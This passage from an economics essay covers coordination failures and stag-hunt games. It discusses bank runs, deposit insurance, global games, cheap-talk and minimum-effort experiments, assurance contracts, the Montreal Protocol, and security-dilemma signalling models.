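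The timing points to a coordination failure. The losses had built up over the previous year, while most depositors stayed. From the announcement, depositors learned something about the bank, and each also learned that the others had heard the same news. Diamond argues that a bank is safer if its depositors don't share a source of information. This bank's depositors worked in one industry, and many knew one another.

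In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a sound bank loses money only because it has to end its investments early. Silicon Valley Bank's securities had lost value because interest rates had risen, and they would have been worth less than the bank paid for them even without a run. The episode therefore fits Goldstein and Pauzner's account of a weak bank better than Diamond and Dybvig's account of a healthy one. We can't tell from the run itself whether the bank could have recovered if its depositors had waited. The failure cost the fund that insures American deposits an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the inspector general's summary as reproduced by beSpacific, a legal research site.

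A company with uninsured deposits lost almost nothing by moving its cash to another bank if the fears proved groundless, but could lose a large part of that cash by staying too long. With payoffs like these, the critical belief is close to one, so even a small doubt about the other depositors makes leaving the better choice.

### Insurance that need never pay

Diamond and Dybvig consider two ways to prevent a panic. One is for the bank to announce that it will stop paying after a set number of withdrawals, which is 25 in Diamond's example. The depositors who can wait would then be certain of their $1.81 and have no reason to run, so the bank would never have to turn anyone away. But if the number of people who need cash varies from year to year, the bank will sometimes have to refuse people who need their money. American banks often suspended payments this way before the 1930s, and the practice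 was unpopular.

With deposit insurance, the government promises that every depositor will receive the agreed amount, however many withdraw. Waiting now pays $1.81 and withdrawing pays $1.28, whatever the others do. In stag hunt terms, the promise raises S, the payoff for cooperating alone, enough that cooperating is always the best choice, so depositors no longer need to form beliefs about one another. Because nobody runs, the government never has to pay.

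The depositors must believe the promise, which is why Diamond and Dybvig think governments are better placed than private insurers to make it. A government can raise taxes after a run has begun, while a private insurer has to hold reserves large enough to cover one. PBS reported that eleven large banks placed $30 billion with First Republic, another struggling bank, in March 2023. But its depositors withdrew more than $100 billion during the crisis, according to CBS News, and regulators closed the bank on 1 May.

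Insurance costs nothing only if panic is the sole danger. If a bank's investments have failed, someone has to bear the loss, as the insurance fund did with Silicon Valley Bank. Insured depositors also have little reason to care how their bank invests, so its managers can take greater risks. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledged this and expected insurance to require regulation. And insurance does not stop a run by depositors it doesn't cover. The American limit was $250,000 per depositor at each bank, far less than many companies kept at Silicon Valley Bank. After the bank failed, the authorities protected even the deposits above the limit.

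### What public news does

The theory of global games predicts that people will follow a cut-off rule, and that public information could make their behaviour less predictable by allowing several equilibria. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested this in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Participants chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid more only if enough of the group chose it. In some sessions everyone saw the exact value of the risky option, and in others each person saw only a private estimate.

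Nearly all the participants used a cut-off, choosing the risky option when its value looked high enough, whether their information was public or private. Those with public information tended to cooperate at slightly lower values, which brought them a little closer to the best outcome for the group. But their behaviour was about as predictable as that of participants with private information. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people use a cut-off more strongly than it supports the theory's explanation, since participants used one even when the theory allowed several equilibria.

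The theoretical result itself depends on how much people know in common. Morris and Shin return to the investment project and add a public report about x. They call the standard deviation of the uncertainty that remains after the report τ, and that of the error in each private reading σ. There is a single equilibrium for every possible report only if

σ²/τ⁴ × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

The private readings must be about three times as accurate as the public report if τ is 0.1, and about 28 times as accurate if τ is 0.01. With a precise enough public report, both investing and not investing can be equilibria, as they are when everybody knows x.

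Even when there is only one equilibrium, a public report can have far more influence than its content justifies. For example, when τ is 0.1 and σ is 0.031, and the report puts x at 0.5, people invest if their best estimate, which combines the report with their own reading, is above 0.5. If the report puts x at 0.45, they invest only if that estimate is above about 0.75. After the slightly worse report, anyone with a favourable reading expects the other person's reading to be lower, and the other person has the same worry about them.

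Morris and Shin use this effect to explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bankers who say only what everyone already knows. They also cite the economist Michael Chwe, who found that advertisers pay more per viewer for very large audiences when selling products that people want partly because others will have them, such as computers that run the same software. Someone who sees an advertisement during the Super Bowl learns about the product and also learns that millions of others have heard of it.

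### The kind of doubt matters

In games with two players and two actions, van Damme and Carlsson's result doesn't depend on how the small errors are distributed, but with more actions it can. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that vanishing errors still lead to a single outcome in a much wider class of games, but which outcome may depend on fine details of the errors. Morris and Shin report an example of this dependence with only two players and four actions.

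Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz made a more general objection in 2007. Global games assume a particular kind of doubt, in which every player observes the same quantity with a small error. Weinstein and Yildiz allowed any small departure from common knowledge, and showed that if reasoning from the players' rationality alone does not rule out an action, some small departure makes it the only reasonable choice. In a stag hunt, such reasoning rules out neither stag nor hare, so either can become the only reasonable choice.

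A variation of the electronic mail game shows how. Suppose the hunters are unsure whether the stag is so weak that one person could catch it alone. The first hunter's computer sends a message only if the stag is an ordinary one that takes two people to catch. If the second hunter hears nothing, she is almost sure that the stag is weak, so she hunts it. Suppose also that the first message gets lost one time in a hundred, and each later message is a quarter as likely to get lost as the one before.

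If the first hunter gets no reply, he is now about 80 percent sure that his message went astray and that she is therefore hunting stag. That is more than the three quarters he needs, so he hunts stag too. The same reasoning applies to any hunter whose last message goes unanswered. A remote possibility that cooperation was safe all along spreads through their beliefs about each other, just as the possibility that there was no stag did before.

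A theorist who predicts caution from small private doubts therefore has to explain why people would have such doubts. The assumption is reasonable for depositors who each judge the same bank's prospects from different, incomplete information. It is harder to defend when people share most of their information, or when they are unsure of one another's motives rather than the project's payoff.

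## When talk, leadership and gradual growth build trust

The computers in the electronic mail game sent automatic reports about the stag, but hunters who doubt each other can also say what they plan to do. Economists call such messages cheap talk if they bind no one and sending them doesn't change any payoff. Cheap talk therefore cannot remove the hare equilibrium and can help only by changing what the hunters expect of each other.

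### Why a promise might prove nothing

In Aumann's game, a hare is worth slightly more when the other hunter goes after the stag.

| Your choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hare | 8 | 7 |

Each hunter wants the other to hunt stag even if he plans to hunt hare himself, so Aumann thought that a hunter's promise to hunt stag is no evidence that he will do so.

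The economist Joseph Farrell found this compelling if the hunter chooses his action before his message, but thought the situation was much less clear if he speaks first. A hunter who has not yet decided has to consider how you will respond to his promise. If he expects you to believe it and hunt stag, his own best choice is stag.

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, distinguish two standards a message might have to meet to be credible. A message is self-committing if a sender who expects to be believed would want to act on it. It is self-signaling if the sender wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not otherwise. In Aumann's game, a promise to hunt stag is self-committing but not self-signaling.

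How far you can trust the promise depends on how likely the sender thinks you are to believe it. If he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that you will believe him and hunt stag, he expects 7.2 from hunting stag and 7.8 from hunting hare, so he promises stag but hunts hare. At 95 percent, he expects 8.55 from stag and 7.95 from hare, so he keeps his promise. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, therefore regards both Aumann's view and the opposing one as internally consistent. In 1996, Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted that Aumann's argument had force, but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to get the hunters to choose stag.

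### One message before the hunt

Three sets of experiments tested who was right. Cooper and colleagues used the game in which a player who hunts hare always gets 800, and so gains nothing by misleading the other player. Either one player or both announced what they intended to do before choosing.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared that game with one like Aumann's. In the second game, players who both chose stag still earned 1,000 points each, but a player who chose hare earned 900 if the other chose stag and 700 if the other also chose hare. The 160 participants, recruited at the University of Manchester, played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions at the same time by computer.

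Charness ran the game with 252 students in Barcelona, who changed partners over ten rounds. One player in each pair marked a slip of paper that read "I intend to play", followed by A or B. Players earned 90 each if both chose stag. A player who chose hare earned 80 if the partner chose stag and 70 if the partner also chose hare, so these games also had Aumann's structure.

The table shows how often both players hunted stag. The figures for Cooper and colleagues, which Charness reports, cover the last 11 of 22 rounds.

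| Experiment | Does a hare hunter gain by misleading? | Who sends a message | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | No | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | Yes | One player | 16% | 86% |

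The Manchester experiment offers the cleanest test of the payoffs, because everything else stayed the same. Players announced stag more than 80 percent of the time in both games. When both players announced stag, both hunted it 137 times out of 148 in the game with the safe hare, but only 32 times out of 130 in the game like Aumann's. Given how others behaved in that game, the most profitable plan was to announce stag and hunt hare. Messages even increased the share of rounds in which one player hunted stag and the other hare, from 27 to 47 percent.

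Clark and colleagues also tested a game in which nobody had a reason to lie. Two stag hunters earned 1,000 each and two hare hunters earned 900 each, but a hare hunter whose partner hunted stag earned only 700, so hare hunters wanted their partners to hunt hare too. Players kept most of their agreements, but only about half the announcements were for stag, and the group settled on hare. Many players seem to have preferred using their message to secure the 900. Credible messages do little to promote stag hunting if people use them to propose hare. This result comes from only one session with messages.

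In Charness's Barcelona experiment, talk worked far better than Aumann's argument suggests. Senders announced stag 95 percent of the time, and in 282 of those 315 cases both players then hunted stag. Lowering the payoff for hunting stag alone from 50 to 0 made almost no difference, even though it meant a player had to be seven-eighths sure, rather than two-thirds sure, that the other would hunt stag for it to be the better choice.

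To test whether people had kept their word only because they disliked breaking a written promise, Charness had another group play a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips of paper. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time but kept the promise only about one time in ten. Such a promise is not even self-committing, because a sender who is believed still gains by defecting.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by having senders choose their action in secret before writing the message. They still announced stag 82 percent of the time, but both players hunted stag in only 38 percent of pairs. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost throughout, two soon hunted hare almost every time, and two remained mixed. On the strictest statistical test, which counts each group as one observation, these results differed significantly from those with the usual order but not from those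 without messages. Standard theory does not obviously explain the difference, because a sender who acts first can foresee what he will say. Charness suggests that the reversed order draws attention to the sender's motive for lying.

The contrast between Barcelona and Manchester is harder to explain. Charness ran the Manchester version of Aumann's game with messages from one player, and both players hunted stag 84 percent of the time. The payoffs alone therefore cannot explain the failure in Manchester. Perhaps people find it harder to interpret two simultaneous announcements than one, or trust a handwritten mark more than a computer message. Students in the two cities may also have expected different things of their partners. Charness could not separate these explanations.

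Two-way messages did better than one-way messages in Cooper and colleagues' game, so they are not always worse. When Charness repeated that game with one sender, most of the shortfall came from the 20 of 120 senders who announced hare. A player who plans to hunt hare for a guaranteed 800 has no reason to hide it.

*Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (Hallers-Haalboom, De Jaegher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which students cooperated more in a stag hunt when they could communicate. Earlier studies had linked conversation about the game to better outcomes, but some had not controlled who could talk, so the more cooperative pairs might have just talked more.

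### Announcements in larger groups

In a larger group, a player has to judge many promises. Blume and Ortmann had groups of nine play the minimum-effort game for eight rounds, using van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs. In eight of the groups, everyone announced a number from 1 to 7 before each round and saw on a screen how many people had announced each number. By the last round, most members were choosing an effort of 7 in six of these eight groups and in none of the four groups without messages. Average earnings were $7.60 with messages and $4.44 without, out of a possible $10.40.

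The messages did not make people bolder at the start, as about 80 percent chose 7 in the first round whether or not they could send messages. The announcements also didn't justify much confidence in that round. Of those who announced 7, 86 percent chose it. Even if all eight of the other players announce 7, and each has an 86 percent chance of choosing it, the chance that all eight will do so is only 30 percent. Extra effort is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50 percent.

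The benefit came in later rounds, probably because after somebody chose a low number, players could see from the messages that most of the others still meant to choose 7 in the next round. Without messages, players learned only that somebody had chosen a low number, which gave them all a reason to expect less next time.

This failed in two groups. One collapsed to the lowest effort, and the other settled mostly on 4 and 5. Many people in these groups announced 7 and then chose something lower, so announcing 7 became poor evidence of what a person would do. Blume and Ortmann found that messages worked more consistently when pay depended on the group's middle effort instead of its lowest. Most members ended at 7 in seven of the eight such groups that had messages, compared with two of the eight that didn't.

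Advice from earlier players can also help, but it matters who else hears it. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (2009), had one generation of players finish the minimum-effort game and pass on advice to the next. Some successors received the advice privately, while for others it was almost or fully common knowledge. Groups were most likely to coordinate when the advice was public. It was already fairly clear what would be best for the group, but a player advised in private still did not know what the others had heard.

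Better coordination within a group can also hurt everyone if the group has a rival. *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* describes a contest between two groups in which the lowest effort by any member determines a group's strength. When people could talk within their own group, they coordinated better and competed more aggressively, and their earnings fell. When they could talk to the rival group, the competition became less destructive and earnings rose.

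### A temporary reward, and people who lead

A group that has already failed has a further problem, because its members have seen one another play safe. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) tested whether a bonus could get such groups to cooperate. In Barcelona and Cleveland, groups of four "employees" played a minimum-effort game for thirty rounds. Each chose to put 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week into a shared task. Each hour cost the employee 5 points, and everyone earned a bonus of 6 points for every hour put in by the member who worked least.

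Because the margin was so small, working more made sense only if an employee was about 83 percent sure that all three others would match the increase, which meant being 94 percent sure of each one. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 groups.

Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 of the groups, which lowered the confidence an employee needed in each colleague to 85, 79 or 71 percent. Effort rose, but the largest increase worked no better than the smaller ones. Of the groups that had fallen to zero, 8 of the 14 with a smaller increase had all four members working the full 40 hours by round 20, compared with 7 of the 24 with the largest. In ten other groups, the experimenters paused and announced the same bonus of 6 again, and the lowest effort did not rise.

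Brandts and Cooper conclude that the higher bonus served mainly as a signal for employees to raise their effort together. All four employees learned of the increase at the same moment, so each had a reason to expect the others to try again. If the bonus had worked only by making effort pay better, the largest increase should have had the most effect, but it did not.

Even so, somebody had to lead. Groups tended to do better when more members responded to the new bonus by raising their effort by at least 20 hours at once, although the relationship narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The number of members who made any increase did not predict success. Where several people moved to high effort and stayed there, the more cautious members usually followed. Otherwise, the leaders gave up and the group returned to low effort.

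Leaders can get others to follow them only if the others can see what they do. The employees saw all four effort choices after every round. In a related experiment, Brandts and Cooper showed people only the lowest effort. These groups were about as likely to fail at first, but much less likely to recover when the bonus rose. If one person works 40 hours and another works none, the lowest effort is zero, so people who see only that figure can't tell that anyone is trying.

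The larger bonus did not have to be permanent to have a lasting effect. When the experimenters cut it from 14 to 10, the average lowest effort kept rising. When they cut it back to the original 6, the average fell sharply but stayed above its original level. A temporary reward would not have this effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where people would have a reason to defect once it ended. In this game, full effort was an equilibrium even at the original bonus, and the employees had only lacked the confidence to choose it.

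One member could still undo the recovery. When the bonus returned to 6, someone dropped below the group's previous minimum in six of the eight groups that were still above zero. In four of them, other members responded by cutting their own effort, and the group settled at a lower level. In the other two, the rest held steady and the one who had dropped came back. Those who hold steady lose more the longer the other member takes to come back, and people seem less willing to do it after a long failure. When Brandts and Cooper waited twenty rounds instead of ten before raising the bonus, about as many employees tried high effort at first, but more of them gave up.

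### Starting small

A group can avoid much of this difficulty by building trust while it is still small. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, started with pairs, which usually coordinate well, and expanded them to twelve people over 22 rounds. Newcomers almost always joined one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. Participants played van Huyck and colleagues' game with every payoff reduced by 40 cents, so a player who chose 7 could lose money.

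In nine sessions, future members sat in the room and saw each round's lowest effort before they joined, and the existing members knew they had seen it. In three other sessions, newcomers waited in another room and did not know the earlier results. Weber also ran five sessions with twelve people from the start.

| How the group of twelve formed | Sessions | Lowest effort on first reaching twelve, or at the end if twelve throughout |
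|---|---|---|
| Twelve from the start | 5 | 1 in all five |
| Grown, newcomers had seen the record | 9 | 7 in three; 5, 4 and 3 in one each; 1 in three |
| Grown, newcomers had not seen the record | 3 | 1 in all three |

Gradual growth helps because members have to trust fewer strangers at once. In a newly formed group of twelve, suppose a member is 90 percent sure that each of the others will choose 7. The chance that all eleven will do so is 31 percent, which is too low to justify the effort. Suppose instead that eleven people have worked together successfully, and each is 99 percent sure of each of the other ten. If they add a newcomer of whom they are only 90 percent sure, each of them still has an 81 percent chance that everyone else will choose 7.

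The record matters to the existing members as well as to the newcomer. A newcomer who has watched ten successful rounds expects the others to choose 7. The others know what the newcomer has seen, so they expect the newcomer to choose 7 too. If the newcomer has seen nothing, both sides have to guess. In all three sessions without the record, the lowest effort had fallen below 7 by the time the group had four members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each session chose a number below 7 in their first round, so the failures did not come from one unusually cautious person.

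The evidence for gradual growth is promising but limited. Of the nine groups whose newcomers had seen the record, three had fallen to the lowest effort by the time they reached twelve members, and another did so soon afterwards. When Weber counts each session as one observation, the differences between the three kinds of session are at best weakly significant. But three grown groups kept an effort of 7 for at least two rounds with twelve members, which no large group had done in the earlier experiments Weber reviews.

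People can also learn from a group's record to expect decline. In one session, the lowest effort fell by one as the group grew, and several members came to expect the next fall and lowered their own effort first. Growing too fast makes such falls likely. In a further experiment, Weber let a participant acting as manager decide when to add people. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, and effort dropped. Two then started again with smaller groups, grew them more slowly, and reached twelve members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

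Letting people leave and regroup may offer a way out for a large group that is already stuck or has a persistent holdout, which Weber's fixed schedules do not. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) had people play a minimum-effort game in which larger groups could earn more, and members could leave their group or merge it with another. Large, efficient groups came to prevail in most communities. They grew from small founding groups whose members chose the highest effort and did not panic when effort occasionally dipped, and people who had doubted at first eventually did the same.

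## Contracts, treaties and costly signals that make cooperation safe

Talk, leadership and gradual growth can persuade people that others will cooperate, but anyone who then cooperates alone still bears the full loss. Contracts and treaties can reduce that loss, and costly signals can help people judge beforehand which partners would fail to cooperate.

### A pledge that lapses

Suppose that five households could dig a shared well. At least four must contribute, each contribution costs 3, and the finished well is worth 5 to every household that can use it. Suppose at first that only contributors may draw water. A household then gains 2 by contributing if at least three of the other four contribute, and loses 3 if they don't, so it needs to be 60 percent sure that they will. If the others decide independently, it must be about 67 percent sure that each one will contribute.

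An assurance contract removes the risk. It is a pledge that binds its signers only if enough households sign, in this case at least four of the five. If fewer sign, the pledges lapse and nobody pays. The table shows one household's payoff, depending on how many of the other four contribute or sign.

| The household's choice | Two or fewer others | Three others | All four others |
|---|---|---|---|
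| Contribute, with no contract | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign the contract | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay out, if only contributors may use the well | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay out, if everyone may use the well | 0 | 0 | 5 |

As long as outsiders get no water, signing can't leave a household worse off than staying out. Both choices yield 0 if two or fewer others sign, and signing yields 2 more if three or four do. The contract raises S, the payoff for cooperating alone, to P, the payoff when everyone plays safe, so the critical belief falls to zero.

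Nobody signing is still an equilibrium, because a lone signature achieves nothing. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, points out that even a small inconvenience, such as walking to the town hall to sign, makes pessimism self-fulfilling. But if the walk reduces a household's payoff by 0.1, the household should now sign as long as it sees more than a 5 percent chance that three others will.

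Some systems for reporting misconduct use the same device, as do proposals for AI developers to pause if their rivals do.

### When outsiders benefit too

Now suppose that anyone may use the well. A household still does best to sign if exactly three others sign, because the project then depends on its signature. But if all four others sign, it gets 5 by staying out and 2 by signing. In one kind of equilibrium, four households sign and the fifth gets water for free, but every household would like to be the fifth. If they can't agree on who that will be, they may each sign with the same probability. Signing and staying out have the same expected payoff when that probability is 8/11, or about 73 percent, and the group then falls short of four signatures about four times in ten.

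Requiring all five signatures removes the temptation to free-ride, since no household can then get water without signing. Tabarrok gives the example of a mayor who announces that work on a dike will begin only if everyone in town agrees to help. But a single refusal keeps the work from starting.

People may do better if each can choose how much to give. In *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), Bagnoli and Lipman consider two neighbours who each value a streetlight at 0.6. The light costs 1, and a collector returns the money if the total falls short. Neither would pay for the light alone, so it is an equilibrium for both to give nothing. But neither has reason to give more than 0.6, so each can work out that he won't get the light unless he offers at least 0.4, and that offering 0.4 costs him nothing if the collection fails. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that such reasoning leads any number of people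 to pay for a light worth more to them in total than it costs, provided that everyone knows what it is worth to everyone else.

Free riding returns when the project can come in several sizes. Suppose two neighbours each value a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7, and that one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. The second light is worth 1.4 to the pair and adds 1.3 to the cost, so they should buy both. At least one of them must then give 1.15 or more. If he gives 1 less, the remaining 1.3 still buys one light, so he saves 1 and loses a light worth only 0.7 to him. Bagnoli and Lipman show that collecting for one light at a time can solve this, but only under stronger assumptions about how people reason. They also expect people to give too little when they don't know one another's valuations.

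### Paying people when the contract fails

Tabarrok proposed a dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur pays a bonus to everyone who accepted if too few people do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which ten people would each gain $100 from a project that costs $800. Each pays $80 if all ten accept. If the bonus were $5, each person who accepted would come out $20 ahead if all ten accepted and $5 ahead if the contract failed.

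| Your choice | At least one other person refuses | All nine others accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $5 | $20 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Accepting is better whatever the others do, so nobody needs to predict what the others will do. If all ten accept, the entrepreneur pays no bonus. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, compare this arrangement to deposit insurance.

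Accepting is always best only if the project needs everyone. If it can succeed without one person, someone who expects enough others to accept will refuse and benefit without contributing. The bonus still helps, because a person who expects the contract to fail will accept to collect it, so everyone refusing is no longer an equilibrium. In the well example, a bonus of 1 raises the probability of each person signing at which signing and staying out are equally good from 73 to 77 percent, and too few people sign about 32 percent of the time instead of 42.

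A greater difficulty is that the entrepreneur seldom knows what the project is worth to each person. Suppose that the values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Tabarrok found that in a large group, the most profitable contract then requires about half the people to accept and succeeds only half the time, even if the project costs nothing to carry out. By his formula, the entrepreneur can expect to earn about $200 from 100 people who value the project at about $5,000 in total, but only about $2,000 from 10,000 people who value it at about $500,000. Earnings grow so slowly because they depend on the chance that the contract gets exactly as many acceptances as it needs, and that chance shrinks as the group grows. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* therefore expresses doubt that these contracts can raise much money unless organisers can identify many people who value the project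 above some minimum.

In experiments, bonuses have helped groups fund more projects, but many projects still failed. Cason and colleagues gave groups of ten students at Purdue University two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The project was worth between 20 and 100 experimental dollars to each student, an amount only that student knew, and every project was worth more to the group than it cost. Without a bonus, the groups funded 43.5 percent of projects. When students whose project failed got their money back plus 20 percent, the groups funded 60.5 percent. When only contributions from the first minute earned the bonus, the groups funded 67 percent, but the difference between the two bonuses was not statistically significant.

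Without a bonus, groups that started slowly tended to give up. When students could earn the bonus at any time, they often waited for one another until the last seconds, and some projects narrowly missed the target. Paying the bonus only for early contributions reduced both the waiting and the amount spent on bonuses. But a third of these projects still failed, although *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* had shown that in theory groups should always succeed if the total bonus is no larger than the project's net value.

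Bonuses also helped when people could earn more by holding out, as landowners can when a developer needs several neighbouring plots. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which owners received a bonus if they agreed to sell and too few others did. In the second half of the sessions, enough owners agreed to sell nearly twice as often with the bonus as without it.

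Offering a bonus can also show how confident an organiser is. In a later paper, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more willing to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it. Investors can therefore treat the offer as evidence that a project is good, and an experiment supported this.

### Treaties with a minimum number of members

No court can reliably make governments keep a contract, but governments can agree that a treaty will take effect only when enough of them have ratified it. The economist Scott Barrett studied when such a threshold makes countries cooperate. Suppose each of ten countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 3.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country will cut alone. Four countries that cut together would each gain 0.5, while three would each lose 0.5.

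If the treaty takes effect at four ratifications, four countries will probably ratify and the other six will probably stay out, since an outsider gets 4. If it requires all ten, every country has a reason to ratify, and each gets 6.5. But a high threshold may not be credible. If one country refused, the other nine could still get 5.5 each by going ahead, so they would be tempted to lower the threshold, and the tenth country can foresee this. The threshold of four doesn't have this problem, because if one of the four members leaves, the other three are better off stopping.

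The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had both a threshold and a penalty for staying out. It would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and together accounted for at least two thirds of 1986 world consumption of the chemicals. The threshold protected early members from having to make cuts while most of the large users carried on as before.

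The members also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This harms outsiders much more when most countries have joined than when few have, because with few members the outsiders can still trade with one another. Barrett argued that the trade restrictions therefore turned a free-riding problem into a coordination problem, in which a country does best to join if enough others do. The threshold helped ensure that enough countries joined.

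The treaty took effect on schedule, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it, but the threshold was only part of the reason. Richer members later agreed to cover poorer members' costs of complying, and American officials had estimated that the United States would benefit from making the cuts even if it acted alone. If they were right, the largest consumer of the chemicals didn't need assurance that other countries would make cuts too.

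### The security dilemma

Governments find it harder to make such agreements about weapons, because a state that disarms alone may lose a war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes states whose preferences follow the order of payoffs in a stag hunt. They would most like to disarm together, then to be armed while the others are not, then for everyone to arm, and least of all to be disarmed while others are armed.

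Unlike hunters, states often make others less safe when they protect themselves. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a powerful navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a powerful navy too, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that it would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring British troops nearer to Berlin. Each new fleet made restraint more dangerous for the other country, which in stag hunt terms lowered that country's S and raised its critical belief.

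A state can sometimes gain by making a rival safer. Jervis reports that around 1960 some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. A government that expects its missiles to survive a first strike can wait to see what the other side does. But the rival also becomes harder to threaten, and may feel freer to act aggressively elsewhere.

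Reassurance can also be a mistake, because some rivals are aggressive. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s were too ready to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, and so followed a policy that would have suited a Germany content with its borders. A state that prefers mutual cooperation, as in a stag hunt, therefore has to find out whether its rival does too.

### Concessions that an aggressor would not make

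A peaceful government can prove its intentions only by taking a step that an aggressor would lose too much by copying. A declaration isn't enough, since an aggressor would make the same one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states are.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out a version of the model from Kydd's 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, with two kinds of state, security seekers and aggressors. A security seeker gets 2 if both states cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperator. For an aggressor, these two payoffs are reversed. Either kind gets 0 if neither state cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone.

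The two states play two rounds. Each knows its own type and thinks the other is a security seeker with probability t, which measures its trust. Payoffs in the first round are α times those in the second, so α measures how much is at stake in the first round relative to the second.

For the gesture to separate the two types, security seekers must prefer to cooperate in the first round and aggressors must prefer not to. If everyone expects this, a state that holds back in the first round gets no cooperation in the second.

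- **A security seeker** that cooperates gets 2α now and 2 later if the other is also a security seeker, and loses α if it is not. If it holds back, it gets α now with probability t and nothing later. It therefore prefers to cooperate if t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α > tα, which simplifies to α(1 − 2t) < 2t.
- **An aggressor** that exploits the other at once gets 2α with probability t and nothing later. If it pretends to be peaceful, it gets α now and 2 later from a security seeker that has come to trust it, but loses α to another aggressor. It prefers not to pretend if 2αt > t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α, which simplifies to α > 2t.

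Both conditions hold when α is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). If t is one half or more, there is no upper limit.

| Trust at the start, t | Aggressors will pretend if α is below | Security seekers will hold back if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Some value of α works unless trust is zero, so Kydd concluded that security seekers can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. But the range of suitable values is very narrow when trust is low. If trust is 10 percent, the first gesture has to put between a fifth and a quarter as much at stake as the cooperation that follows. To choose the right concession, a government would need to know quite precisely how much the other side trusted it.

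Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that wanted only to be safe could give up those tanks more easily than one that planned to invade Western Europe. But the Soviet economy was in trouble, so other governments could not be sure that the cuts showed a lasting change of intentions.

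Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 people, mostly undergraduates, whom they assigned to play as security seekers or aggressors. Security seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the first round's stakes were a fifth of the second's, and nearly 85 percent when the first round's stakes were twice the second's. A cooperative first move was therefore better evidence that a player was a security seeker when more was at stake in the first round. As the theory predicts, pairs of security seekers were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first round's stakes were intermediate.

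But they cooperated far less than the model predicts. Even at the best level of stakes, both players cooperated in the second round in only a little over 40 percent of these pairs. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being a security seeker, 60 to 80 percent of the pairs failed even at intermediate stakes. Many security seekers who should have cooperated first did not, and those players learned less from a partner's cooperative move. Governments may reason more carefully than students playing for a dollar, but they may also find it harder to tell how much the other side gives up by making a gesture.

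Gestures can have larger effects when outsiders may learn of them. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models reassurance between successive generations and finds that even a small chance of a leak can lead to lasting peace or lasting conflict between the two sides, because their reputations become public.

### Dividing a commitment into small steps

If a single gesture isn't convincing enough, the parties can split a large transaction into a series of smaller ones, as Jervis recommends, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before it risks more. Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000) shows how small cooperative gestures can also build trust among many players.

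In the original stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hunter has to be 75 percent sure that the other will hunt stag. Suppose the hunters split the hunt into ten equal parts and can see each other's choice after each part. One plan is to start with stag, continue as long as the partner does, and switch to hare if the partner doesn't. If the partner follows the same plan, the hunter gets 4. If the partner hunts hare throughout, the hunter gets nothing from the first part and 0.3 from each of the other nine, or 2.7 in total. Hunting hare throughout yields 3, so starting with stag is better if the partner is more than 23 percent likely to follow the same plan. With a hundred parts, the threshold falls to about 3 percent.

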